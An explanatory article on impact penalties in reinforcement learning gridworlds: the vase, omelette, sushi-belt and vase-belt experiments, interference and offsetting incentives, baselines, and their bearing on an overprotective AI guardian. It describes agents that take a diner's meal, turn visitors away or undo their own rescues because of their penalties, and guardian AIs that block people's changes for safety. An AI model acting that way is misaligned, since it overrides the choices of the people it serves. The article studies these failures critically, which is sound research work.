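# Interference incentives in side-effect penalties, and what they suggest about an overprotective AI guardian

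## Side effects, impact penalties and protective mandates

An impact penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings. Designers use it to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent's task did not require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Researchers began to propose and test such penalties in the second half of the 2010s, and they soon found that some versions gave the agent a reason to stop people from changing things, or to undo the useful work it had just done. Those results come from very small simulated worlds. They may still matter for the much larger proposal to give an advanced AI the job of protecting humanity from catastrophe, because such an AI would also have an objective that counts certain changes as losses.

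### Agents, rewards and gridworlds

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent is in some state, a description of its world at that moment. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward that depends on the action and the state it was taken in. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, or the probability of each action if the agent acts partly at random. Training is a search for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

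Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead is worth γ^k times its full value. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 50 a hundred steps away is worth about 18 now, so the agent has some reason to reach it sooner.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the agent always has a "noop", an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. This lets an experimenter ask what would have happened without the agent, a question with a clear answer in a simulation. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, conceded on the podcast AXRP that "doing nothing" is much less well defined in the real world.

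The simulations are mostly gridworlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a gridworld as a two-dimensional grid of cells in which the agent occupies one cell and moves to adjacent ones. The paper's grids are at most ten cells by ten. In several of them, the agent loses one point for every step and earns 50 for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode (a single run). A second score, hidden from the agent, measures how well it met the designer's real standard, which includes safety. An agent can do very well on the first score and badly on the second. Leike and colleagues regard these grids as a minimal check, since an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a more complicated one.

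### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. This reward leaves the robot indifferent to everything except the box, and an indifferent agent may cause a great deal of disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

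A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase in its path can attach a negative reward to breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls or cause many other kinds of damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. The task part is comparatively easy to write because the designer has thought about the task the agent was built for. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. They also limit the problem to side effects that would still occur if an oracle handed the agent the best possible policy for its reward. Better learning does not prevent these side effects, and if anything, a more capable agent will find the short path through the vase more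 reliably.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tested the vase problem in a gridworld with a vase on the shortest path to the goal and a longer path around it. After training, an agent with no added incentive broke the vase in every episode.

Some changes are surely improvements, but Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people want. This seems right for a furnished room, where somebody chose to put the vase where it is. The presumption against change is weaker where people are busy changing things themselves.

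The simplest rule would forbid the agent to do anything irreversible. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a counterexample, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, so a flat ban on making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette however large the reward for it. The ban ignores whether the agent could do its task without the irreversible act. The agent can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs.

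Softening the ban into a bonus for being able to return to the starting state does not solve the problem either. Once the task has forced one irreversible act, the agent has lost the bonus, and further damage brings no extra penalty. The penalty is the same whether it breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. Krakovna and colleagues observed this in 2020 experiments with a variant of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Their agent had to collect coins, which disappeared on collection, so it could not return to the starting state after picking up the first one. Agents with the reversibility bonus then pushed boxes into irrecoverable positions exactly as often as agents without it, twice per episode with two boxes and three times with three.

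### How an impact penalty works

What the omelette calls for is a price on side effects in place of a prohibition. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues gave it in 2018, the agent receives at every time step

reward = r − β · d(s; b)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world, and b is the baseline, a reference state with which the penalty compares s. The deviation measure d gives the size of the difference between s and b. The scaling parameter β sets how many points of task reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of deviation. Lindner and colleagues, who write λ for β, say that this form covers most proposals in the literature.

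The baseline might be the world as it was when the agent started, as it would be now had the agent never acted, or as it would be had the agent skipped only its latest action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that in this literature the baseline is a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance. Researchers disagree somewhat about how benign it has to be. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat the baseline as what happens by default, which may be bad but is not caused by the agent. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe course of action. Doing nothing would not qualify in their example of a car on a highway, where it would probably lead to a crash. The 2018 paper had already noted, in a similar case, that if the default at every moment is a crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

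A designer could measure deviation simply by counting the objects that have changed. The two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, are based instead on what the agent could still reach or achieve from its current state.

A small example shows what β does. In a room with the scoring above, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. The straight path takes five steps and breaks the vase on the third, while the detour takes seven steps and breaks nothing. Without a side-effect penalty, the straight path scores 45 and the detour 43, so the agent breaks the vase to gain two points.

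Now let the baseline be the room with the vase intact, and let d equal 1 whenever the vase is broken and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The penalty applies at every step, so if the vase breaks on the third step, the agent loses β three times before the episode ends. The straight path then has a return of 45 − 3β, and the detour has a higher return when β exceeds two thirds.

With the same numbers, making the omelette takes five steps, the agent breaks the eggs on the third, and the finished dish earns 50 points. Cooking is again worth 45 − 3β, but the alternative, declining to cook, is worth 0 instead of 43, so the agent cooks until β reaches 15.

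| β | Through the vase | Around the vase | Making the omelette | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.5 | 43 | 43.5 | breaks the vase, cooks |
| 5 | 30 | 43 | 30 | spares the vase, cooks |
| 20 | −15 | 43 | −15 | spares the vase, refuses to cook |

The figures are invented, but incentives of this size are typical of the test environments. In one of Leike and colleagues' grids, a box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it into a corner is the quicker solution. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses that grid, reports that pushing the box into the corner earns 45 visible points but a hidden score of 35, while the careful route earns 43 on both.

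The example also shows a limit of the penalty. It distinguishes breaking the vase from breaking the eggs by how much the agent gains from each, which is only a rough guide to whether the damage was necessary. If the detour took sixty steps, sparing the vase would require a β above 18, but a β that high would also stop the agent from cooking, so no single value would handle both cases correctly.

In practice, experimenters find the weight β by trial. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best average performance, which requires access to the hidden score. Their 2020 method doesn't use the hidden score and instead takes the highest value that still lets the agent complete its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one the system adjusts as it runs, and derives formal guarantees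 on how often violations occur.

Side-effect penalties are not yet a finished technology. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, argued that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed further research before they could be applied to large, changing worlds. Researchers have since raised the same concern about language models that operate software tools, though according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), they have done so mostly when evaluating agents and less often when training them.

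### Guardian mandates and overprotection

Vases stand in for larger things. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested that many imagined AI catastrophes are side effects in the same sense. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips converts the Earth into paperclips along the way. Low impact appeals to her as a minimal form of alignment because an AI that leaves most of the world alone might avoid such disasters even if nobody managed to specify everything people value.

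Other proposals give an advanced AI a guardian mandate, which is a standing instruction to protect humanity from existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become). An early version is the "AI Nanny" that AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). This system is somewhat more intelligent than people, has worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and protects humanity from its own technology while people work out how to build something better. Its goals require it to block new technologies that could get in the way of its work, to have a strong inhibition against anything a large majority of people would oppose, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. A guardian mandate can be much simpler. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) mentions that an aligned AI might have the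 final goal of saving humans from harm "on some reasonable definition of harm", and what such an AI would do depends heavily on that definition.

Overprotection means preventing, for the sake of safety, changes that people have good reason to make. A guardian that closes every vaccine laboratory because the same equipment could produce a pathogen is probably overprotective, but one that stops a terrorist group from releasing a pathogen is not. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes a domestic case, in which someone worried about another person's health buys a system to monitor that person and report back. If the monitored person cares more about privacy than safety, the system serves the buyer's idea of a good life, not the monitored person's. *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises the questions of when an AI may resist what people say they want in the name of their longer-term flourishing,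 and who has the standing to define flourishing. One premise of Goertzel's argument is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, so his nanny has to step down, although 200 years is already a long time. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a nanny that permanently prevents the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

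An objective that guards against loss may also give its holder reasons to stop people from changing things. This is clear for one crude impact penalty, which penalizes every departure from the initial state. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent with this penalty will resist all other sources of change, including "the actions of any other agents". An impact penalty restrains an agent while it does something else, whereas a guardian's task is protection itself, so it is meant to stop people in some cases. The worry is that it would stop them far more than it should because of how its objective measures loss. The case for that worry rests on an analogy with the toy results.

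Researchers use toy worlds because a grid with one agent, one task and one dish of food can isolate a single incentive that would be hard to separate from others in a richer setting. Such a world cannot show how strong that incentive would be in an advanced AI with many goals, or whether anyone would build a guardian whose objective resembles the grid's penalty.

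## Interference: when a penalty rewards stopping other people

In the vase room, only the agent changes anything, so it caused every difference from the starting state. In most places, other people change things too. An impact penalty that compares the world with its starting state then penalizes the agent for their changes as well as its own, and the agent can sometimes reduce the penalty by stopping those people.

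### The dish on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built the standard demonstration in 2018. Their Sushi environment is a gridworld restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. A dish of sushi is on the belt, and a hungry diner eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for the unrelated task of reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and it loses no points for taking steps. It can get there by stepping into the dish's square, which removes the dish from the belt, or by going left and then down, which leaves the dish alone. Both routes take the same number of steps.

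Because the routes tie, the task gives the agent no reason to take the sushi, so if the agent regularly takes it, the penalty must be the cause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Krakovna co-founded, describes the conveyor belt as a test for bad incentives that a penalty might introduce, so an agent with no penalty should behave correctly. In the vase room, by contrast, the agent without a penalty did the damage. An earlier version of the restaurant had no reward. *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post that summarizes the experiments, reports that the learning did not settle in that version and that adding a rewarded goal fixed this.

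If we add a penalty, the starting-state baseline is a natural first choice, and earlier work on safe exploration had used it to train agents that preserve a way back to where they began. When the episode starts, the dish is intact and on the belt. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for states that it could have reached from there but no longer can. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, whether on the belt, on the floor or next to the goal. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach many of those states, so its penalty is lower.

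Suppose, with invented numbers, that the meal puts half of all states out of the agent's reach, taking the dish away puts only a fifth out of reach, and the penalty applies for ten steps. With β at 1, the agent scores 50 − 5 = 45 points if it lets the diner eat and 50 − 2 = 48 if it takes the sushi. Cutting β to 0.01 changes the totals to 49.95 and 49.98, so the agent still does better by taking the sushi. A weak penalty is as bad as a strong one here because the task reward is 50 either way.

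Attainable utility leads to the same behavior, because some of the other goals it considers require the sushi. On AXRP, Krakovna illustrated the general pattern with a sandwich. Eating a sandwich eliminates every option that involves it, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open has an incentive to take the sandwich away from a person who would eat it. The penalty is the same whether the person ate the food or the agent destroyed it.

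### What the agents did in 2018

The agents in the 2018 experiments learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each combination of state and action in a table and gradually adjusts it toward the rewards that follow. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It acted randomly at first, then less so, and for the last 1,000 episodes always took the action with the highest value in its table. The researchers tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures, and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random numbers. They scaled the hidden performance score so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 meant taking the sushi.

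| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 0, takes the sushi | near 1 | near 1 |
| Attainable utility | 0, takes the sushi | near 1 | near 1 |
| Unreachability | does not interfere | near 1 | near 1 |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so it left the sushi alone most of the time. The routes tied, so the agent had no reason to take the dish or to avoid its square, which probably explains why it did not score 1.

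The zeros are the best results across the eight values of β that the researchers tried. This fits the arithmetic above, in which no positive β removes the incentive. Two other design choices, how to discount distant states and whether to penalize gains as well as losses, made little difference in this environment. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that a separate implementation, made for the paper on attainable utility, gave similar results.

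With either inaction baseline, the penalty did slightly better than no penalty. The diner gets the sushi if the agent does nothing, so taking it away counts as the agent's side effect and lowers the agent's reward. This gives the agent a reason to leave the sushi for the diner when its reward would otherwise be the same either way.

The odd result is plain unreachability, which measures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Combined with the starting-state baseline, it should have made the agent protect the dish, but it did not. Krakovna explained why on AXRP. The belt runs one way, so even an agent that takes the sushi cannot restore the original arrangement, with the dish at the start of the belt and the agent in the right place. The penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does, and a constant penalty gives no reason to prefer one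 route to another of equal length. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says that unreachability avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

Krakovna called this an artifact of the gridworld and said she would have expected the measure to cause interference. If the belt could run backwards, so that the dish could be put back where it started, the agent would presumably take the dish to keep that possibility open. The exception should not count in favor of unreachability, because it happens only when the penalty is already at its maximum. That does no harm in the restaurant, but it also let the Sokoban agents push boxes into corners.

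Krakovna and colleagues also expected interference from a method by Rohin Shah and colleagues that infers human preferences from the starting state, assuming that people have already arranged their surroundings to their liking. That assumption suits a tidy room, but not a restaurant where people are still eating, because they haven't finished changing things to suit themselves.

### A definition that leaves out the task

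For some time, researchers had an example of an interference incentive but no definition. Slides by Krakovna, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "no interference incentive" among the desirable properties of a side-effects measure and explain it as penalizing the agent only for its own effects, not for events in the environment or the effects of other agents. The slides don't give a way to check whether a proposed penalty has this property. Krakovna said on AXRP that other researchers had used the Sushi environment but interpreted it differently than she intended, and that she blamed her own earlier explanation.

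In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a test for interference incentives. It uses a baseline policy, π′, which represents the default course of action and usually consists of doing nothing. The task reward is set to zero everywhere, so the agent receives only the auxiliary reward, which the designer added to discourage side effects. (An impact penalty is a negative auxiliary reward.) The researchers assume that an agent should depart from the default only to do its task, so without a task it has no good reason to depart. If some other policy still earns more than the default, the extra reward is the interference incentive.

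To write this down, let r_aux(s) be the auxiliary reward in state s, and let W be the total a policy π can expect from it, starting in state s₀:

W_π(s₀) = E[ r_aux(s₀) + γ · r_aux(s₁) + γ² · r_aux(s₂) + … ]

There is an interference incentive if, for at least one policy π,

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In the restaurant, this means taking away the 50 points for reaching the goal. The default is to stand still while the diner eats. With relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent can score higher than the default by walking over and removing the dish, so it has an interference incentive.

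The paper proves the point for a world with only two states. Its auxiliary reward is a bonus for being able to carry out possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching some goal state. A future task that would take the agent N steps counts for γ^N, and an impossible one counts for nothing. Before the episode ends, the bonus at each step is

r_aux(s) = β · (1 − γ) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

where F(i) is the probability that future task i comes up and V_i(s) is its value from state s. The factor 1 − γ is there because the authors treat the discount as the chance that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the chance that a future task starts now.

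The two states, x₀ and x₁, can be pictured as the dish on the belt and the empty plate. Action a leads irreversibly from x₀ to x₁, and action b keeps the world in x₀. The default is always to take action a, so an agent that always takes action b blocks a change that would otherwise happen.

This example uses a γ of 0.9 and two equally likely future tasks, reaching x₀ and reaching x₁. In x₀, the agent has reached the first goal (value 1) and is one step from the second (value 0.9). Its bonus is β × 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.095β per step. In x₁, it has reached the second goal but can no longer reach the first, so its bonus is β × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05β per step.

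Both policies start in x₀ and collect 0.095β there. The discounted weights of all later steps (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) add up to 9. After the first step, following the default therefore earns 9 × 0.05β = 0.45β, and blocking the change earns 9 × 0.095β = 0.855β. Blocking earns 0.405β more, so the bonus creates an interference incentive for every positive β.

The advantage arises because the agent can't reverse the change from x₀ to x₁. From x₀ it can still reach x₁ with a delay of one step, but from x₁ it can never return. The delay reduces one task's value by a tenth, which is less than the agent would lose by letting the change happen, since that would eliminate the other task's entire value.

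Changing the probabilities does not easily remove the incentive. According to the paper's general formula, it exists whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ at 0.9, the agent has a reason to block the meal unless the task that needs the empty plate is at least ten times as likely as the task that needs the sushi. With γ at 0.99, it must be at least a hundred times as likely. A more patient agent has a stronger reason to interfere because a short delay matters less to it, while a permanent loss matters just as much.

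Once the task reward is restored, the agent will give up as much as the gap of 0.405β in discounted task reward to prevent the change. With β at 10, that is a little over four points. Whether the agent interferes depends on how much task reward it would lose by taking the detour, so a penalty can contain an interference incentive for years without anyone noticing, until the agent can interfere while losing little reward.

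### Comparing with a world where the agent did nothing

The fix is to compare the current state of the world with an inaction baseline, the state it would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that baseline the diner has eaten the sushi, so the agent isn't penalized for its absence. Anything that happens regardless of the agent is in both states and adds nothing to the penalty.

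On AXRP, Krakovna said the comparison with inaction came from an earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, which defined inaction as the AI system never being turned on. Krakovna and colleagues instead used a policy that always takes the noop action, because it is easier to simulate. The stepwise version of the comparison, which branches off from the agent's last action, also prevents interference in the restaurant example. The two versions differ in whether the agent gains by undoing its own work, which is called offsetting.

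The 2020 method compares two simulated agents that pursue the same future goal. One starts from the state the real agent has reached. The other, the reference agent, starts from the state the baseline policy would have reached by the same time. If one arrives early, it waits for the other. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both have arrived, so in a deterministic world, where the same actions always have the same results, the task is worth γ to the power of the longer of the two times. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the task is worth nothing. In the restaurant, the reference agent can't do anything with a dish that the diner has already eaten, so none of the sushi tasks add to the bonus.

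Krakovna and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, in a deterministic world, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. For each future task at each moment, the real agent's credit depends on the longer of the two times, which is never shorter than the reference agent's time. Because γ is below 1, a longer time means less credit, so the real agent never gets more than the reference agent would get alone. The same limit holds for the total over all moments and tasks. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so the two times are equal and it gets the full amount.

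If the agent follows the default in the two-state example with the reference agent added, both agents are in x₁, only the second goal counts, and the total bonus beyond the first step is still 0.45β. If the agent blocks the change, it stays in x₀ while the reference agent is in x₁. The first goal is then worth nothing because the reference agent cannot reach it, and the second is worth 0.9 because the reference agent has to wait one step for the real agent. The bonus is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × β = 0.045β per step.

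| Auxiliary reward beyond the first step | Follow the default | Block the change |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks without a baseline policy | 0.45β | 0.855β |
| Future tasks with a baseline policy | 0.45β | 0.405β |

Blocking now produces a loss of 0.045β instead of a gain of 0.405β. In deterministic worlds, according to the paper, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so the result also applies to relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

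A simpler argument applies to any deviation measure that is never negative and equals zero when the two states are identical. In a deterministic world, an agent that does nothing always matches the inaction baseline, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible. The guarantee therefore requires very little of the penalty, and even one so harsh that the agent never acted would satisfy it.

The experiments in the same paper used a slightly different restaurant. In 2018 the two routes were equally long, but here the route that interferes with the sushi was longer, so interfering delayed the agent. The researchers counted interferences per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. The exact agents, run with 10 seeds, computed the future-task bonus directly. The other agents, run with 50 seeds, estimated it with a universal value function approximator, a small neural network that takes a current state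 and a goal state and predicts how achievable the goal is.

| Auxiliary reward | Interferences per episode, exact | Interferences per episode, neural approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – |
| Reversibility | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0.64 |
| Future tasks, with baseline policy | 0 | 0.05 |

Without a baseline policy, the exact agent took the sushi every time, even though this made its route longer. Krakovna and colleagues checked that each exact agent had converged to the best possible policy for its reward, so this wasn't a failure of learning. They also chose the highest β compatible with the task, which makes any interference incentive as strong as the task allows. The agents without an auxiliary reward went straight to the goal. So did those with the reversibility bonus, because the starting state was again out of reach.

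The repair worked less well with a neural network, leaving about one interference in every twenty episodes. The proposition guarantees no incentive to interfere only when the bonus is computed correctly, and the network's estimate of it can be wrong. Still, the baseline policy removed more than nine tenths of the interference. In the other test environments (vase, box and coin), agents with the same kind of bonus caused exactly as many side effects with a baseline policy as without one, because nothing happens by default there for the baseline to filter out.

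### The visitor who sometimes breaks the vase

Proposition 2 applies only to deterministic worlds. Krakovna and colleagues give an example where the outcome is random. An agent's default is to stay where it is in a room. A visitor walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. So the right comparison depends on what this particular visitor was going to do.

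The incentive to interfere appears when chance events in the reference world are independent of those in the agent's world. In a simple example that counts only future tasks needing the vase and ignores delays, the agent scores 1 if the vase is intact in both worlds and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in each world with probability 0.9, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent keeps the visitor out, the vase in its own world is certain to survive, and the expected score rises to 0.9, the probability that the vase survives in the reference world. The agent therefore gains 0.09 on average by turning a visitor away, even though nine out of ten visitors would have done no harm.

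If chance events turn out the same way in both worlds, the agent gains nothing by keeping the visitor out. When it does nothing, the two vases survive or break together, and the expected credit is 0.9. When it keeps the visitor out, its own vase always survives but the reference vase still breaks one time in ten, so the expected credit is again 0.9. An agent that breaks the vase itself gets 0. The paper's appendix suggests this approach, requiring the default to be optimal for each fixed random seed of the environment. In a simulation, the seed is a number that determines every chance event in advance, so the experimenter can run both worlds from the same seed. According to the paper, it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, and on AXRP in 2021 Krakovna called the answer not very satisfying and the problem open.

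Structural causal models let us state the idea without a simulator. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses these models, in which all randomness comes from background variables and everything else is determined by those variables and earlier events. "The same luck" then means the same values of the background variables. To work out what would have happened under a different action, we use the observations to update the probabilities of those values, then rerun the model with that action.

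This makes the comparison precise, but someone still has to know the background variables. An agent that watches a visitor stumble into the vase learns how the visit would have gone without its interference, but an agent that locks the door can't find out whether it prevented an accident. It has to fall back on the 10% average, which created the incentive to interfere.

Inaction can be a poor baseline even in a deterministic world. Lindner and colleagues discuss chaotic environments such as the weather, where a tiny action eventually changes almost everything, so any action looks like an enormous deviation from the inaction baseline. Unless the penalty weight is small, the agent does nothing. If the weight is small, the penalty may fail to distinguish a hurricane from ordinary changes in the weather. Proposition 2 still holds in such a world, but that is little help if the agent is useless.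 Krakovna raised a related difficulty on AXRP. When an agent works continuously for a long time, the world in which it never acted drifts further from the real one, and the comparison stops being useful.

### Rescues count as interference

The formal definition of interference treats the default as the thing to protect and does not mention people. It covers a diner, a gust of wind and a rusting pipe in the same way, since each is part of what happens by default. Still, Krakovna said on AXRP that interference has a lot to do with human autonomy, and added afterwards that an agent with an interference incentive might try to gain control of its environment, both to keep it stable and to prevent people from eliminating options.

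It also doesn't matter whether the event was good or bad. If the sushi were a button battery and the diner were a toddler about to swallow it, the starting-state baseline would give the agent the same reason to take the object away. By the definition, taking the battery for the sake of the auxiliary reward is interference in the same sense as taking the diner's sushi, although nobody would want the agent to leave the battery on the belt.

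If the designer includes the toddler's safety in the task reward, the same rescue is no longer interference, because the agent would have no reason to do it without the task reward. The definition classifies actions by which part of the reward motivates them and leaves it to the task to determine which events to prevent, which is reasonable for an agent that fetches boxes.

The repaired penalty still doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the two-state example with a baseline policy, the agent receives a penalty of 0.045β for blocking the change, whether x₁ represents an eaten dish or a poisoned child. A designer who wants the agent to rescue the child has to foresee the rescue and reward it by more than 0.045β. Lindner and colleagues rely on the deviation measure to separate negative side effects from neutral and positive ones, but the basic forms of relative reachability and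 attainable utility count options whether or not anyone would want them.

The definition has another kind of gap, which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out to Krakovna. It only requires the default to be the best policy when there is no task, and it does not rank the other policies. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 10 points for standing still, 8 for taking the sushi on the way to the goal and 7 for reaching the goal without touching it. Standing still is best, so by the definition there is no interference incentive. If reaching the goal then earns 50 more points, taking the sushi earns 58 and leaving it earns 57, so the agent takes the diner's meal. Krakovna agreed that this was a real problem and called her definition a candidate, "not the final answer".

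The formal definition can also be too broad. With unreachability and the starting-state baseline, the agent in the 2018 restaurant receives the maximum penalty at every step until the episode ends. If the 50-point reward for reaching the goal is removed but reaching it still ends the episode, the agent does better by hurrying there than by standing still. This formally counts as an interference incentive, even though the agent stops nobody from doing anything.

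Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task method cannot distinguish good high-impact actions from bad ones. They also describe a case in which the future-task method's repair fails. Suppose somebody will build a destructive AI that makes most states of the world unreachable unless the agent intervenes, and the baseline policy is to do nothing. The reference agent ends up in the ruined world and can no longer complete any sensible future task. Since the real agent gets credit only for tasks the reference agent can also complete, its auxiliary reward falls to zero, even if it has prevented the disaster. From then on, the real agent has only its task reward, and nothing discourages side effects.

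Schimpf and Fluri present this as a hypothesis, which they derived from the algorithm without running an experiment. The logic looks right for a near-total disaster. A smaller one would cancel only part of the protection, because the reference agent could still complete the remaining tasks. But the same thing happens on a small scale whenever something is going to be lost anyway. If a visitor would have knocked over the vase at noon and the agent has kept him out, the vase is still standing at one o'clock, and the agent can break it without penalty.

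## Offsetting: when a penalty rewards undoing the agent's own work

An agent with the inaction baseline has no reason to take the diner's sushi, but it may have a reason to destroy something it has just rescued. If a vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points at every step until the vase breaks. Offsetting means undoing one's own effects in this way to return the world to the baseline.

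### The vase on the belt

In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in a second conveyor belt environment, called Vase. A vase rides on the belt and breaks when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and then leave it alone.

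Suppose the agent takes the vase off at step 3, and the vase would have broken at step 5 if the agent had done nothing (the numbers are invented). Let the deviation be 1 at each step where the vase's position or condition differs from the do-nothing world, and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Do-nothing world | Agent leaves the vase off | Agent puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | on the belt | off the belt: 50 − β | off the belt: 50 − β |
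| 4 | on the belt | off the belt: −β | on the belt, one square behind: −β |
| 5 | broken | off the belt: −β | on the belt: −β |
| 6 to 20 | broken | off the belt: −β per step | broken: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 50 − 18β | 50 − 3β |

Putting the vase back is worth 15β more, so the agent prefers it for every positive β. The 50 points don't affect this choice, because the agent collects them before it returns the vase to the belt.

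In the experiments, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1. Agents penalized with the starting-state baseline all did well too, although the same baseline had made agents take the diner's food. The two belts work the same way, and the baseline gives the agent a reason to save whatever is on them, but here the designer happens to want the object saved.

### Why some penalties escaped

With the inaction baseline, the outcome depended on two details of the deviation measure. A discounted measure gives a state less credit the longer the agent would take to reach it, while an undiscounted measure depends only on whether the agent can reach it. A decrease-only measure counts only lost options, while an absolute measure also counts gained ones.

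A simplified version with two states, vase intact and vase broken, shows why these details matter. If the agent had done nothing, only the broken state would be reachable after step 5. An agent that has saved the vase is in the intact state and could still reach the broken one by putting the vase back, which takes, say, four steps. With the researchers' discount of 0.99, the reachability of the broken state is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. Saving the vase has therefore made the intact state reachable and the broken state slightly less reachable. The middle column below gives the resulting deviation, and the last column gives the behavior Krakovna and colleagues observed.

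| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Deviation while the vase is safe | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.039 | put it back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | left it off |
| Relative reachability, discounted, decrease-only | 0.020 | put it back |
| Relative reachability, discounted, absolute | 0.520 | put it back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, decrease-only | 0 | left it off |
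| Relative reachability, undiscounted, absolute | 0.5 | put it back |

The agent left the vase alone in exactly the cases where the deviation is zero. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only permanent losses doesn't penalize it, and the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

Attainable utility fits the pattern less well. The absolute version produced offsetting, as expected. The discounted, decrease-only version sometimes avoided it. This surprised the researchers, who thought the learning had probably failed to converge. They did not report results for an undiscounted version because of similar problems.

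The drawback of the undiscounted, decrease-only measures is that they ignore every change the agent could reverse. A cleaning robot could carry all the furniture into the garden without penalty, as long as it could carry it back. These measures also leave the vase's rescue unpenalized only if the agent can still break the vase. If it locked the vase in a cabinet it could not open, it could no longer reach the broken state, and the simplified deviation would rise from 0 to 0.5. An agent with this penalty therefore has a reason to rescue things only in ways it could undo.

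### Penalizing each action once

The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive for every measure in the table. It leaves out only the agent's latest action, so it already includes everything the agent did before that. Krakovna and colleagues credit this baseline to earlier work by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli.

When the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 3, the penalty compares that with leaving the vase on the belt, so the agent loses β. At step 4, the baseline already has the vase off the belt, so standing still incurs no penalty, while putting the vase back is a new deviation and loses another β. The totals are about 50 − β for leaving the vase off and 50 − 2β for putting it back. All the stepwise penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested did well in this environment.

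In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact one step later, when the penalty for that action is computed. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage, because the vase would now break even if the agent did nothing.

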